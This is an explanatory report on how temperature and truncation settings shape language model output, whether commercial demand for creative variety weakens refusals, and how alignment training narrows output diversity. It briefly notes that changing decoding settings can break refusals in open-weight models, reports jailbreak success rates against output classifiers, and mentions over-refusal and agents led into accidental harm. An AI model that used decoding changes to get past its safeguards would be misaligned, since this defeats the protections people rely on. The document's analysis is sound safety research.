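# Commercial Demand for Creative Variety and the Safety of Language Model Decoding Settings

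## What are decoding settings, and who chooses them?

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a raw score, or logit, for each one. A higher score means the token fits the preceding text better. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, then software picks one token and appends it to the text. The model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. Picking the tokens is called decoding, and decoding settings are the numbers that control it. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how random the pick is.

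Changing these settings does not change the model. Together AI, a company that runs models for paying customers, illustrates their use with two prompts. Always taking the most probable token works well after "The capital of France is", but when the prompt asks for a poem about loneliness, it produces the same stale rhymes, because the most probable word is also the most predictable. Developers of products for fiction, brainstorming or synthetic data (text that a model generates for training or testing other models) therefore have a reason to increase the randomness.

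Decoding settings may affect safety because the software picks the words of a refusal, a reply in which the model declines a request, by the same procedure as the words of a poem. A customer who changes the settings to get livelier poems might also get less reliable refusals.

### From scores to probabilities

The standard formula is the softmax with temperature, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out as follows (in slightly different notation):

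p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's original distribution.

Suppose a story has reached "Behind the door stood a" and the vocabulary holds only three words: "man" with a logit of 2, "child" with 1 and "fox" with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "man" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The table gives the results for the other temperatures. It also lists the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is zero when one word is certain and reaches its maximum, 1.58 bits for three words, when all are equally likely.

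| Temperature | man | child | fox | Entropy (bits) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.47 | 2.8 |

The last column is 2 to the power of the entropy (or e to that power if the entropy uses natural logarithms). It gives the number of equally likely choices that would have the same entropy. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) also interpret it this way in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, when they measure how much of the space of valid answers a model covers. The story has the equivalent of just over one and a half equally likely continuations at T = 0.5 and nearly three at T = 2.

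Temperature never changes the ranking of the words, so "man" stays the most likely at any finite setting. It changes the odds between any two words, which the formula raises to the power 1/T. "Man" beats "fox" by 7.4 to 1 at T = 1, by 55 to 1 at T = 0.5 and by only 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. The effect is largest where the model was nearly certain. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real model completing a sentence that says rainbows result from "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. At T = 1, "light" has 98.3% of the probability and "sunlight" 1.3%, which is odds of about 76 to 1. At T = 3, the odds fall to about 4 to 1 and "light" has only 34.4%, which leaves nearly two thirds of the probability to other words.

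### Cutting off the unlikely words

A real vocabulary has something like 200,000 tokens, most of them absurd in any given position. Each absurd token is very improbable, but Holtzman and colleagues found that tens of thousands of them together carry too much probability, which they called the "unreliable tail". With GPT-2, a model from 2019, drawing from the full distribution produced incoherent text. Even if each draw has only a 1% chance of landing on a bad token, a 100-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

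The crudest remedy is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Engineers write it as T = 0. The formula would divide by zero at that value, so software skips the random draw instead. Even greedy decoding is not fully deterministic. Together AI warns that hardware and the batching of requests can slightly change the scores from one run to the next.

Truncation sampling is the compromise. The software throws away the less probable tokens, rescales the rest so that they sum to 1, and draws from those. The common methods differ in where they cut:

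- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens. The system in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) wrote its stories this way, drawing each word from the ten likeliest, because fully random sampling let in words that derailed the text.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because a fixed k is too generous when the model is confident and too strict when many words would do.
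- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1 for ordinary use.

Applied to the three-word story after temperature has done its work, with k = 2, p = 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1, they keep these words:

| Temperature | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | man | man, child | man, child | man, child |
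| 1 | man | man, child | man, child | all three |
| 2 | man | man, child | all three | all three |

Temperature doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because it doesn't change their ranking. Top-p admits "fox" at T = 2 because "man" and "child" together have only 81% of the probability, short of the required 90%. Min-p already admits it at T = 1, where "fox" has 9.0% and the cut-off is 6.65%, a tenth of the top token's 66.5%. But min-p is not always the looser rule. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, it keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water", "moisture" and others. The effect of a temperature therefore depends heavily on the truncation method used with it. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with its default top-p of 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of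 its completions as degenerate at T = 1.5, and nearly all of them at T = 2. They had to switch to another truncation method to get readable text at those temperatures.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers add refusal through alignment training, after a model has learned to predict text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions across several model families. It finds that the base versions, which are trained only to predict text, almost never refuse, while the instruction-tuned versions refuse reliably.

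Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They assemble prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability of each target token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with only about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. For its open model Nemotron 3 Nano, the chipmaker NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts and common jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training), balanced them with safe ones, and filtered the answers through a safety classifier before training on them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that prompts about self-harm came with templates that encourage the use of suicide-prevention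 helplines.

Preference training usually follows. Each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The developers of the Index SLM model built over 100,000 such pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that they used refusals the model had generated itself, because human-written refusals, to which the model gave low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that the instruction tuning that teaches models to refuse harmful requests also makes them refuse harmless ones more often, which researchers call over-refusal.

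OpenAI has moved away from training its models to either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how o3, an older model, refused a plainly suspicious question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound but answered a neutrally worded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each training answer for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and rewarded the product h × s. A fully unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The model can therefore score well with a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, or with a refusal that offers a constructive alternative. Anyone who counts refusals in such a model has to decide how to classify the partial answers.

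This kind of training makes certain wording more likely after certain prompts. It doesn't install a rule, so decoding still has to draw that wording. If a refusal's opening word is 99 times as likely as the only alternative at T = 1, it is about 10 times as likely at T = 2, and the alternative's probability rises from 1% to about 9%. Real vocabularies, truncation and the many ways to phrase a refusal complicate the calculation, but the effect has been measured. Across seven open-weight models at T = 2, Howard and colleagues found that sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals produced by greedy decoding.

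### Filters outside the model

A provider can also put separate classifiers around the model, one to check the prompt before the model answers and one to check the answer as it is generated. Anthropic does this for Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Exstill* (2026) explains that the output classifier scores the reply token by token and stops it once the score crosses a threshold. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

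An input filter reads the prompt, which is the same at every temperature. An output filter reads the generated text, so it may catch harmful answers that a model with weakened refusals fails to block, though it could miss some, and odd high-temperature prose could make them harder to detect. A model with good filters can therefore lose refusals and still deliver little harmful text, while the same model without filters has only its own refusals to rely on.

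### One request, from provider to user

Four parties can be involved in producing a single reply. The provider trains the model, the host runs it as a service, the deployer builds a product on that service, and the user types the request. One firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is the provider, host and deployer of ChatGPT.

For example, when a user of a small company's fiction-writing app asks for the next scene of a ghost story, the app adds its own instructions to the request and sets a temperature of, say, 1.1. It then sends the request to a host through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The user probably never sees the temperature. Usually, the user's only control is a "regenerate" button, which draws a new response from the same distribution.

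The provider of a closed model decides whether API requests can set a temperature, and in 2026 several large providers stopped allowing this for their recent models. The deployer can change only the settings that the API still exposes.

With an open-weight model, by contrast, the provider can only recommend settings. It publishes them in a small configuration file, which hosting software tends to follow unless someone overrides it. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, follows the file by default, according to its *Generative Models*, and a single line of code overrides this. Modular's serving engine uses the values in the request first, then the model creator's defaults, then its own, according to Modular's documentation. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* notes that the creator's file for Llama 3.3 70B specifies a temperature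 of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A deployer who leaves the settings alone therefore gets fairly cautious ones, and high temperature can weaken refusals only if someone has changed the setting.

Some deployers reach a model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts and accepts temperatures from 0 to 2. If a request contains no temperature, OpenRouter adds none, and the host's default applies. The same model can have several hosts, and not all of them support every setting. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a host may receive a request with a setting it does not support and ignore that setting, unless the customer has asked for hosts that support every setting in the request. A deployer who pairs a high temperature with min-p to keep the prose coherent could therefore get the high temperature without min-p.

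| Party | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Decides which settings the service accepts | Recommends defaults, cannot enforce them |
| Host | Often the provider itself | Sets the defaults and limits of its own service |
| Deployer | Changes what the service accepts | Changes what the host accepts, or everything if it runs the model itself |
| User | Changes what the product exposes | The same, or everything on the user's own machine |

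Control over filters is divided in the same way. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some developers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its API and products. Whoever can raise an open-weight model's temperature may therefore also be the one who decides whether a filter backs up its refusals.

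### The claim as a chain

The claim that commercial demand for variety weakens safeguards depends on four steps: customers want varied output, deployers therefore choose higher-entropy settings, those settings make refusals less reliable, and the missed refusals lead to more harm. Any one of these steps can be false even if the other three are true.

Demand for variety does not necessarily lead deployers to raise the temperature. Together AI advises customers with bad output to fix the prompt before changing the sampling settings, and its suggested temperature range for creative writing, 0.9 to 1.1, stays close to the model's own distribution. Raising the temperature also may not give customers the variety they want. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability it takes from the most likely words goes to invalid continuations instead of rare good ones. Deployers who learn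 this may look for other ways to get variety.

When deployers raise the temperature, the damage to refusals depends on the model, how much they raise it, and the truncation they pair with it. Deliberate attacks on open-weight models show that changing decoding settings can break refusals, but they are weak evidence about the effects of commercial demand for creative variety, because the attackers would change the settings even without that demand.

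A lost refusal can cause harm only if the request is dangerous, the answer is coherent and useful, and no later safeguard stops it. If the request was innocent and refusing it would have been a mistake, the user is better off. The answer may also be gibberish or too vague to help anyone do damage, or an output filter may stop it halfway.

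## Which applications want more varied output, and what settings do they use?

Customers clearly want varied output in three kinds of application: creative writing and roleplay, brainstorming, and synthetic data. Their reasons differ, and many seek variety without raising the temperature above 1. The public evidence on their settings is mostly advice, presets and accounts of research pipelines, and very little of it records the settings that working products use.

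### Creative writing and roleplay

In roleplay, a user and a model take turns writing a story, with the model playing one or more characters. A user may exchange hundreds of messages with the same character, and so soon notices the phrases the model repeats. A novelist has a similar problem with a tool that offers the same version of a scene ten times, and either customer can cancel their subscription over the repetition.

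Companies that sell writing software compete on how varied its output is. Sudowrite, which makes a program for novelists, advertises its fiction model Muse by saying that ordinary AI "spews clichés" and that the company measured clichés during Muse's training and removed them. Novelcrafter's *Tuning Model Settings* (2026), a guide to a rival program, suggests changing the temperature when the prose is too boring and predictable. Marketing and help pages are decent evidence of what the companies think customers care about, but they don't show how many customers leave because of stale prose.

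The best data on the size of this market comes from the intermediary OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming another 15–20%. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of all tokens on the platform by late 2025, so roleplay on these models was about a sixth of the total, not counting roleplay on closed models.

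Aubakirova and colleagues did not see the prompts. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier, which used up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to assign topic labels with confidence scores. The study ignored labels scoring below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broad categories. Consistent labelling began only in May 2025, so the category shares cover a few months of 2025, although other parts of the study cover a full year.

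The sample's size, 2.5 million requests out of a billion (0.25%), is less of a problem than who is in it. OpenRouter classified only the prompts of users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. That probably overrepresents hobbyists on a budget, who may well do more roleplay than the average customer. But people who write explicit fiction have an obvious reason to turn the discount down, which would lower the figure. The sample also excludes companies that buy directly from a provider and enthusiasts who run a model on their own computer.

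The roleplay category also includes more than roleplay. Nearly 60% of its tokens were labelled as roleplaying games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. In another version of the study, Aubakirova and colleagues list adult content as a separate category. If adult content makes up about the same share of roleplay on open-weight models, counting it separately would reduce the 52% to roughly 44%. Most of the study's analyses also leave out prompts that fitted no category, so the 52% may be a share of classified tokens only.

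Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both firms benefit if the market seems large and varied, with customers who need many models. It is less clear that either benefits from overstating roleplay in particular.

Newer figures suggest the mix has changed. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 15 September, shows that most of the ten largest apps that allow tracking are coding agents, and none mentions roleplay in its description. The page doesn't give roleplay's share of usage, and because it counts tokens rather than people, a coding agent that repeatedly reads a whole codebase can outrank an app with far more users. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that Chinese open-weight models now account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage. In 2025, roleplay made up only about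 33% of the use of those models, behind programming and technology combined at 39%. If roleplay's share of their use hasn't changed, its share of all open-weight traffic is now well below 52%, though the total amount of roleplay may still have grown.

People use ChatGPT very differently. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that writing made up 28.1% of conversations when the service had 700 million weekly users. But most of that writing was tasks like emails, edits and translations, and the study classed only 1.4% of usage as writing fiction. Claude is even further from the roleplay market, at least on OpenRouter, where Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up over 80% of its use. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use there of models from the Chinese company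 DeepSeek.

Roleplay is a small share of use on the big American services but a major use of open-weight models, whose decoding settings the provider can't enforce. It was also shifting toward open-weight models, as closed models' share of OpenRouter's roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% by the autumn.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest this is because open models often have fewer content filters and are easier to customize, so customers may not be going there to raise the temperature. They have no data on users' motives, but the explanation fits how companies sell these products. Sudowrite promotes Muse as having "no filters" on the same page that promises unique prose. A customer who picks a model because it will write graphic violence has chosen weaker safeguards, and they would be weaker at any temperature. Many of the same people want both variety and permissiveness,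 so a link between creative products and weak refusals wouldn't show that decoding settings caused the weak refusals.

### The settings that writers and roleplayers use

Novelcrafter applies the provider's default whenever someone adds a model, and writers who change nothing keep it. These defaults can differ widely between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the default is the fairly cautious temperature of 0.6 already mentioned. For a newer open-weight model, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a recommended temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 1.0, which means sampling from the model's full distribution. A writing app could therefore move its users to much more random decoding just by switching models, without anyone intending it.

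Hobbyists share more adventurous settings. Sphiratrioth's *Silly Tavern Presets* offers ready-made configurations for SillyTavern, a program enthusiasts use to roleplay with a model of their choice. One family of presets comes in versions with temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. In the earlier example of a refusal's opening word, a temperature of 1.3 would raise the alternative's probability from 1% to a little under 3%, well below the 9% at T = 2.

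Some services also let customers change the truncation. NovelAI, a story-writing service, recommends min-p as one of its main samplers in *Slider Settings* and suggests experimenting with values near zero, such as 0.02, which truncates less than the 0.05 to 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues advise. Ant Ling, the provider of the Ling models, recommends a top-k of 60 to 100 for creative tasks and 20 to 40 for code. A deployer who follows that advice can get more varied text without changing the temperature.

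Sudowrite gives its customers a creativity dial instead of a numeric setting. In the feature request *Quicker access to 'Creativity' (temperature) and model select*, a customer took the dial to be temperature and reported changing it a lot when setting up a project. The customer counted five positions in one menu and eleven in another, where the top position was labeled as possibly too creative. The dial could change the temperature, the instructions to the model, or both, so its positions can't be converted into values of T.

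In *Spicy AI Writer*, a post on Sudowrite's site, Capucho recommends that romance authors use the dial to control how explicit a scene gets. The post says higher settings push Muse past "safe, predictable phrasing". This is unusually close to the claim that demand for variety weakens safeguards, since the company presents one control as a way to get both fresher prose and bolder content. But the post is a sales pitch for a model that the company already advertises as unfiltered, and refusals aren't mainly meant to prevent love scenes between adults in novels.

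Aubakirova and colleagues place roleplay among the uses that cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. A company with thin margins should find raising the temperature attractive because it doesn't change the price of a token, while writing five drafts and keeping the freshest one multiplies the number of output tokens by five. But coherence limits how far anyone can raise the temperature. A roleplay character has to stay consistent from one message to the next, and users who complain about repetition will complain just as much if a knight forgets which kingdom he serves.

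### Brainstorming

A brainstorming tool is useful only as long as it keeps producing ideas the user hasn't seen, rather than rewording earlier ones. Repetition is a bigger problem when many people use the same model, since two companies that ask for a product name may be offered the same one.

The OpenRouter study has no category for brainstorming. OpenAI's study classed 3.9% of ChatGPT usage as creative ideation, nearly three times the share for fiction. The true figure may be higher, because requests for marketing angles or research questions might be counted under another heading. Most people who brainstorm with ChatGPT use the ordinary app, where they can't set the temperature.

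Developers who build their own brainstorming tools are often advised to raise the temperature, but the recommended increases are modest. *Temperature*, by the model-hosting company DigitalOcean, recommends a higher value for agents that brainstorm, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.7. GPT for Work's *Set the creativity level* describes a slider that also stops at 1, in an add-on for using models in Microsoft Word. Cohere's *Temperature* recommends values below 1 for tasks with a correct answer, and warns that a model that starts repeating itself may need a higher temperature.

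In products like the first two, raising the temperature only moves the output back towards the distribution the model learned. Going from 0.7 to 1.0 makes an unlikely answer to a dangerous request more likely, but customers of a service that caps temperature at 1 can't make the probabilities flatter than they were after training.

Researchers have tried much higher temperatures. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using models to produce the kind of observations about consumers that market researchers collect. The team varied the temperature up to 1.8, although OpenAI's interface allowed 2, because too many responses above 1.8 were degenerate. They then used the same values for models from other companies. Choosing a limit based on readability makes sense for harmless questions about shoppers, but a company that copied the method for a more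 sensitive subject would be using a limit chosen without considering refusals.

### Synthetic data

Researchers can measure how much repetition in synthetic data harms a model by training one on the data and testing it. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B to write 1,000 school maths problems with solutions, then fine-tuned a much smaller Llama model on them. The small model's score on 500 problems from GSM8K, a standard maths test, fell from 21.8% before this training to 17.8% afterwards.

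Companies routinely use synthetic data to train modern models, but there is no public count of how much they generate. Zhu and colleagues list Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Nemotron 4 and o3-mini among the models trained with it.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the instruction-tuned model's problems were too alike. To check, they converted each problem into a vector representing its meaning and measured the average cosine similarity across all pairs, which is higher when the set is less varied. The average was 0.421 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.313 for its base version. They found the same pattern with emails and newsgroup posts. In 500 posts, the instruction-tuned model covered 14 of 20 possible topics and the base model covered 19. Coding questions were the exception, because the base model kept copying phrases from the examples in its prompt.

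The base model produced more varied data than the instruction-tuned models even at a lower temperature. Zhu and colleagues ran the base model at 0.7 and the instruction-tuned models at the highest temperature that still gave coherent data, which was 1.0 for Llama and 1.2 for GPT-4o. For emails, they had to lower GPT-4o to 1.0. In further tests, changing the temperature made no meaningful difference to how useful the instruction-tuned models' data was.

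They also tried to get variety through the prompt, using GPT-4o:

- **Personas:** the model writes each item as a different character. Average similarity on maths problems fell from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base model's. But the difference was mostly in the decoration of the problems, with much the same maths underneath.
- **Several items in one reply:** the model can see what it has already written and avoid it. Similarity among emails fell from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350.
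- **Changing examples:** each prompt shows a different random selection of real items. This helped a little with emails, and the maths problems came out more alike than before.

In their own method, BARE, a base model writes a rough draft from three examples. An instruction-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7 then rewrites the draft, keeping its idea while improving qualities such as realism and correctness. With Llama 3.1 70B in both roles, the small model's score rose to 29.8%. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, it reached 35.8%.

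Variety explains only part of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama for both steps, the score still rose from 17.8% to 25.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from revising the drafts. The remaining gap of 4.4 points is 22 questions out of 500, which could partly be luck, but the gap was similar, at 5 points, when GPT-4o did the rewriting, so the base model probably helps.

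BARE's users switch to base models for drafting because they want more variety, and base models almost never refuse. The temperature stays at 0.7 throughout, so a check for risky decoding settings alone would find nothing wrong. The rewriting model may decline to polish a dangerous draft, but its instructions concern data quality, and the method has no separate safety check. This hardly matters for school maths, but it would matter more if a company used the same method for medical dialogues or chemistry questions.

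Another pipeline, which produces test data rather than training data, gets its variety from seeds and prompts. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic instructions that lead computer-use agents, which operate a computer on someone's behalf, to accidentally cause damage. They began with ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark and added templates of common harms. A model then proposed many small changes to each task through verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks for several answers and their probabilities. The team ran the altered tasks, revised them based on what the agent did, and checked that they still looked innocent. They started with 361 altered tasks and released 117 successful, human-verified ones.

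Safety filters are poorly suited to a project like that, since removing every harmful scenario would defeat its purpose. People checked the scenarios instead, which was feasible because there were only 117.

### How unsafe text can enter a training set unread

Training sets are usually far too large for people to read in full, so a data pipeline can generate a dangerous answer, accept it and pass it on for training without anybody seeing it. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, at least the user sees it.

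Suppose a developer generates a million question-and-answer pairs and 1,000 of them contain something unsafe. A reviewer who reads 500 pairs chosen at random has a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. A safety classifier that catches 95% of the unsafe pairs would do much better but still miss 50.

Many pipelines rely on other automatic checks, which can test whether an answer has the right format, is correct and differs enough from those already in the set. A clear, accurate and original answer to a dangerous question passes all three. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a filter for near-duplicates may remove most of them, and a developer who wants usable answers may delete the rest. If a model refuses a question nine times and answers it once, this filtering can leave only the answer. Fine-tuning on that answer then makes similar ones more likely in the next model, at every temperature.

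This is an inference from how such pipelines work, not a documented accident. It also depends on the subject, since prompts for maths problems rarely produce anything to refuse, while prompts for realistic conversations, fiction or security questions do so more often. If a higher temperature makes refusals less reliable, it would produce more unsafe samples, and drafting with a base model could add more.

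The obvious remedy is to run every sample through a safety classifier, as NVIDIA did with the answers in its safety data for Nemotron 3 Nano. Developers naturally take that precaution when they already know the prompts are dangerous. Unread samples are more likely to be included in data that nobody thought was relevant to safety.

### What developers actually set

Public code gives more direct evidence of the settings applications use. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) built a program that scans Python code for questionable uses of language models, and ran it on 692 open-source projects. It found 4,219 model requests that set no temperature, across 304 of the projects (43.9%).

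The count is approximate. When the researchers checked a sample of files by hand, about one in five of these warnings was wrong, often because the project set the temperature in a different file that the program didn't connect to the request. The program also missed some real cases. The other 56% of projects may not have set a temperature for every request, and the study didn't record the values developers chose, so it doesn't show how many were high. Its projects cover all kinds of software, with no separate figure for creative products.

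Even so, many developers leave at least some requests at the default temperature. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, points out that defaults differ between providers and can change over time, so a product's behaviour may shift without any change to its code. It recommends 0 to 0.3 for precise automated tasks and 0.7 to 1.0 for creative generation, and advises against extremes. OpenRouter gives 1.0 as the conventional default, which is the top of that creative range, so a developer who followed the paper's advice for a story generator could end up lowering the temperature.

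There is little direct evidence that anyone sets the temperature above 1 to get more variety. It includes a hobbyist's preset at 1.3, the 1.2 that Zhu and colleagues used with GPT-4o, and the consumer-insight study's maximum of 1.8. Two of these are research projects, and none shows how many people use such settings in a product. Together AI recommends 0.9 to 1.1 for creative writing, which is only slightly above 1 at its highest. Some creative apps probably use higher temperatures than this, since many programs offer a temperature slider and guides often suggest adjusting it, but how many do so and how high they go is a guess.

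OpenRouter could replace much of the guesswork with data, because it receives the temperature set in each request and already sorts a sample of its traffic into categories such as roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown of temperatures by category. Such a breakdown could still mislead, because a requested temperature isn't always the one a model runs at. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that when its models reason before answering, the service accepts a temperature without an error message but ignores it. A roleplay app could send a temperature of 1.3 with every message and be counted as a high-temperature product, even though the setting had no effect on the text its users received.

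## Does alignment training make models less varied?

Aligned models produce less varied output than the base models they come from, and on open-ended tasks the difference is large. Zhu and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Llama wrote maths problems that were more alike than those from its base version. Other researchers have measured the same pattern in stories, summaries and random numbers. It is much less certain that safety training causes this loss of variety. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and to write answers people like, and most of the evidence suggests that those parts of the training are the cause. If that is right, a company that loosened its safeguards to get livelier prose would gain little.

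### The alignment tax

Some researchers call the lost variety an "alignment tax", although the term originally meant something broader. EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI rather than an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worried that making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants might conflict with making it competent. If aligned models perform worse, developers have a reason to skip alignment.

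Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured this loss of capability in Anthropic's early models. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, then tested whether the model could still do tasks such as writing Python functions. The smallest models got worse, while the large ones did about as well as before. But a prompt is a much milder intervention than the training developers use today.

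*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) instead uses the term to mean lost variety. A model can lose variety while its capability improves. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the clearest example, from the open Olmo 3 models. Alignment training made the models' stories 63% less varied in meaning, yet an AI judge preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A developer who reads only one story per prompt would see the improvement without noticing that the stories have become more alike.

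### How researchers measure variety

Severe loss of variety is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model's output concentrates on a few typical answers when many would be valid. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that the term came from an older kind of generative model and that researchers apply it loosely to language models. A study's findings therefore depend a good deal on what its researchers count as mode collapse.

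The simplest method counts distinct phrases, as the share of word sequences in a set of responses that don't repeat earlier ones. It takes little compute, but it treats "time is a river" and "the hours flow by like a stream" as completely different. Semantic distance avoids this by comparing meanings. It is one minus the average cosine similarity that Zhu and colleagues used, so a higher figure means more variety.

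A third method estimates how many different answers a set contains. Karouzos and colleagues use the Vendi score, calculated from the similarities between responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. The base version of Olmo 3 scored 6.9 when it wrote 16 stories from one prompt, and the aligned versions scored about 2.6.

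These measures can move in opposite directions. On the same story prompts, the distinct-phrase score of one aligned Olmo model rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. It used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. A company that tested its writing app only for repeated phrases would have concluded that alignment training made the app's output more varied.

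### How much narrower aligned models are

Much of the early evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training in which a scoring model trained on human judgements rewards answers people would like. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise the results, RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

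*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) looked at tasks where predictability is a handicap. Aligned models asked for a random number favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some situations, so an opponent could exploit them. In creative writing, they favoured pleasantness over originality. Models that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

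Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing token by token. Their branching factor is the number of plausible next tokens a model has, on average, at each step. It extends the effective number of options, calculated earlier for a single word of a story, to a whole text:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the total entropy of the text the model might write, using natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens.

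Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, for base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks ranged from exam questions to news articles and stories. Alignment training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was largest at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2 in extreme cases. Alignment had a greater effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

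Differences in branching factor compound as a text gets longer. On story writing, the branching factor of one publicly released series of models fell from 4.05 before alignment training to 2.17 after it. If those figures held at every token, a ten-token passage would have about 1.2 million effective continuations before training and about 2,300 afterwards.

The branching factor counts tokens rather than ideas, so some of the drop may only mean that an aligned model opens its answers the same way each time. The size of the drop also depends on the task, and it can be very small. On science exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the largest Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after.

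Customers also care whether switching to another company's model would help. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 responses to each from every model tested. It gives detailed results for 25 models. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

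Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 responses that fell into two visible groups. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text from each other's models, but they couldn't check this because the companies keep their training secret.

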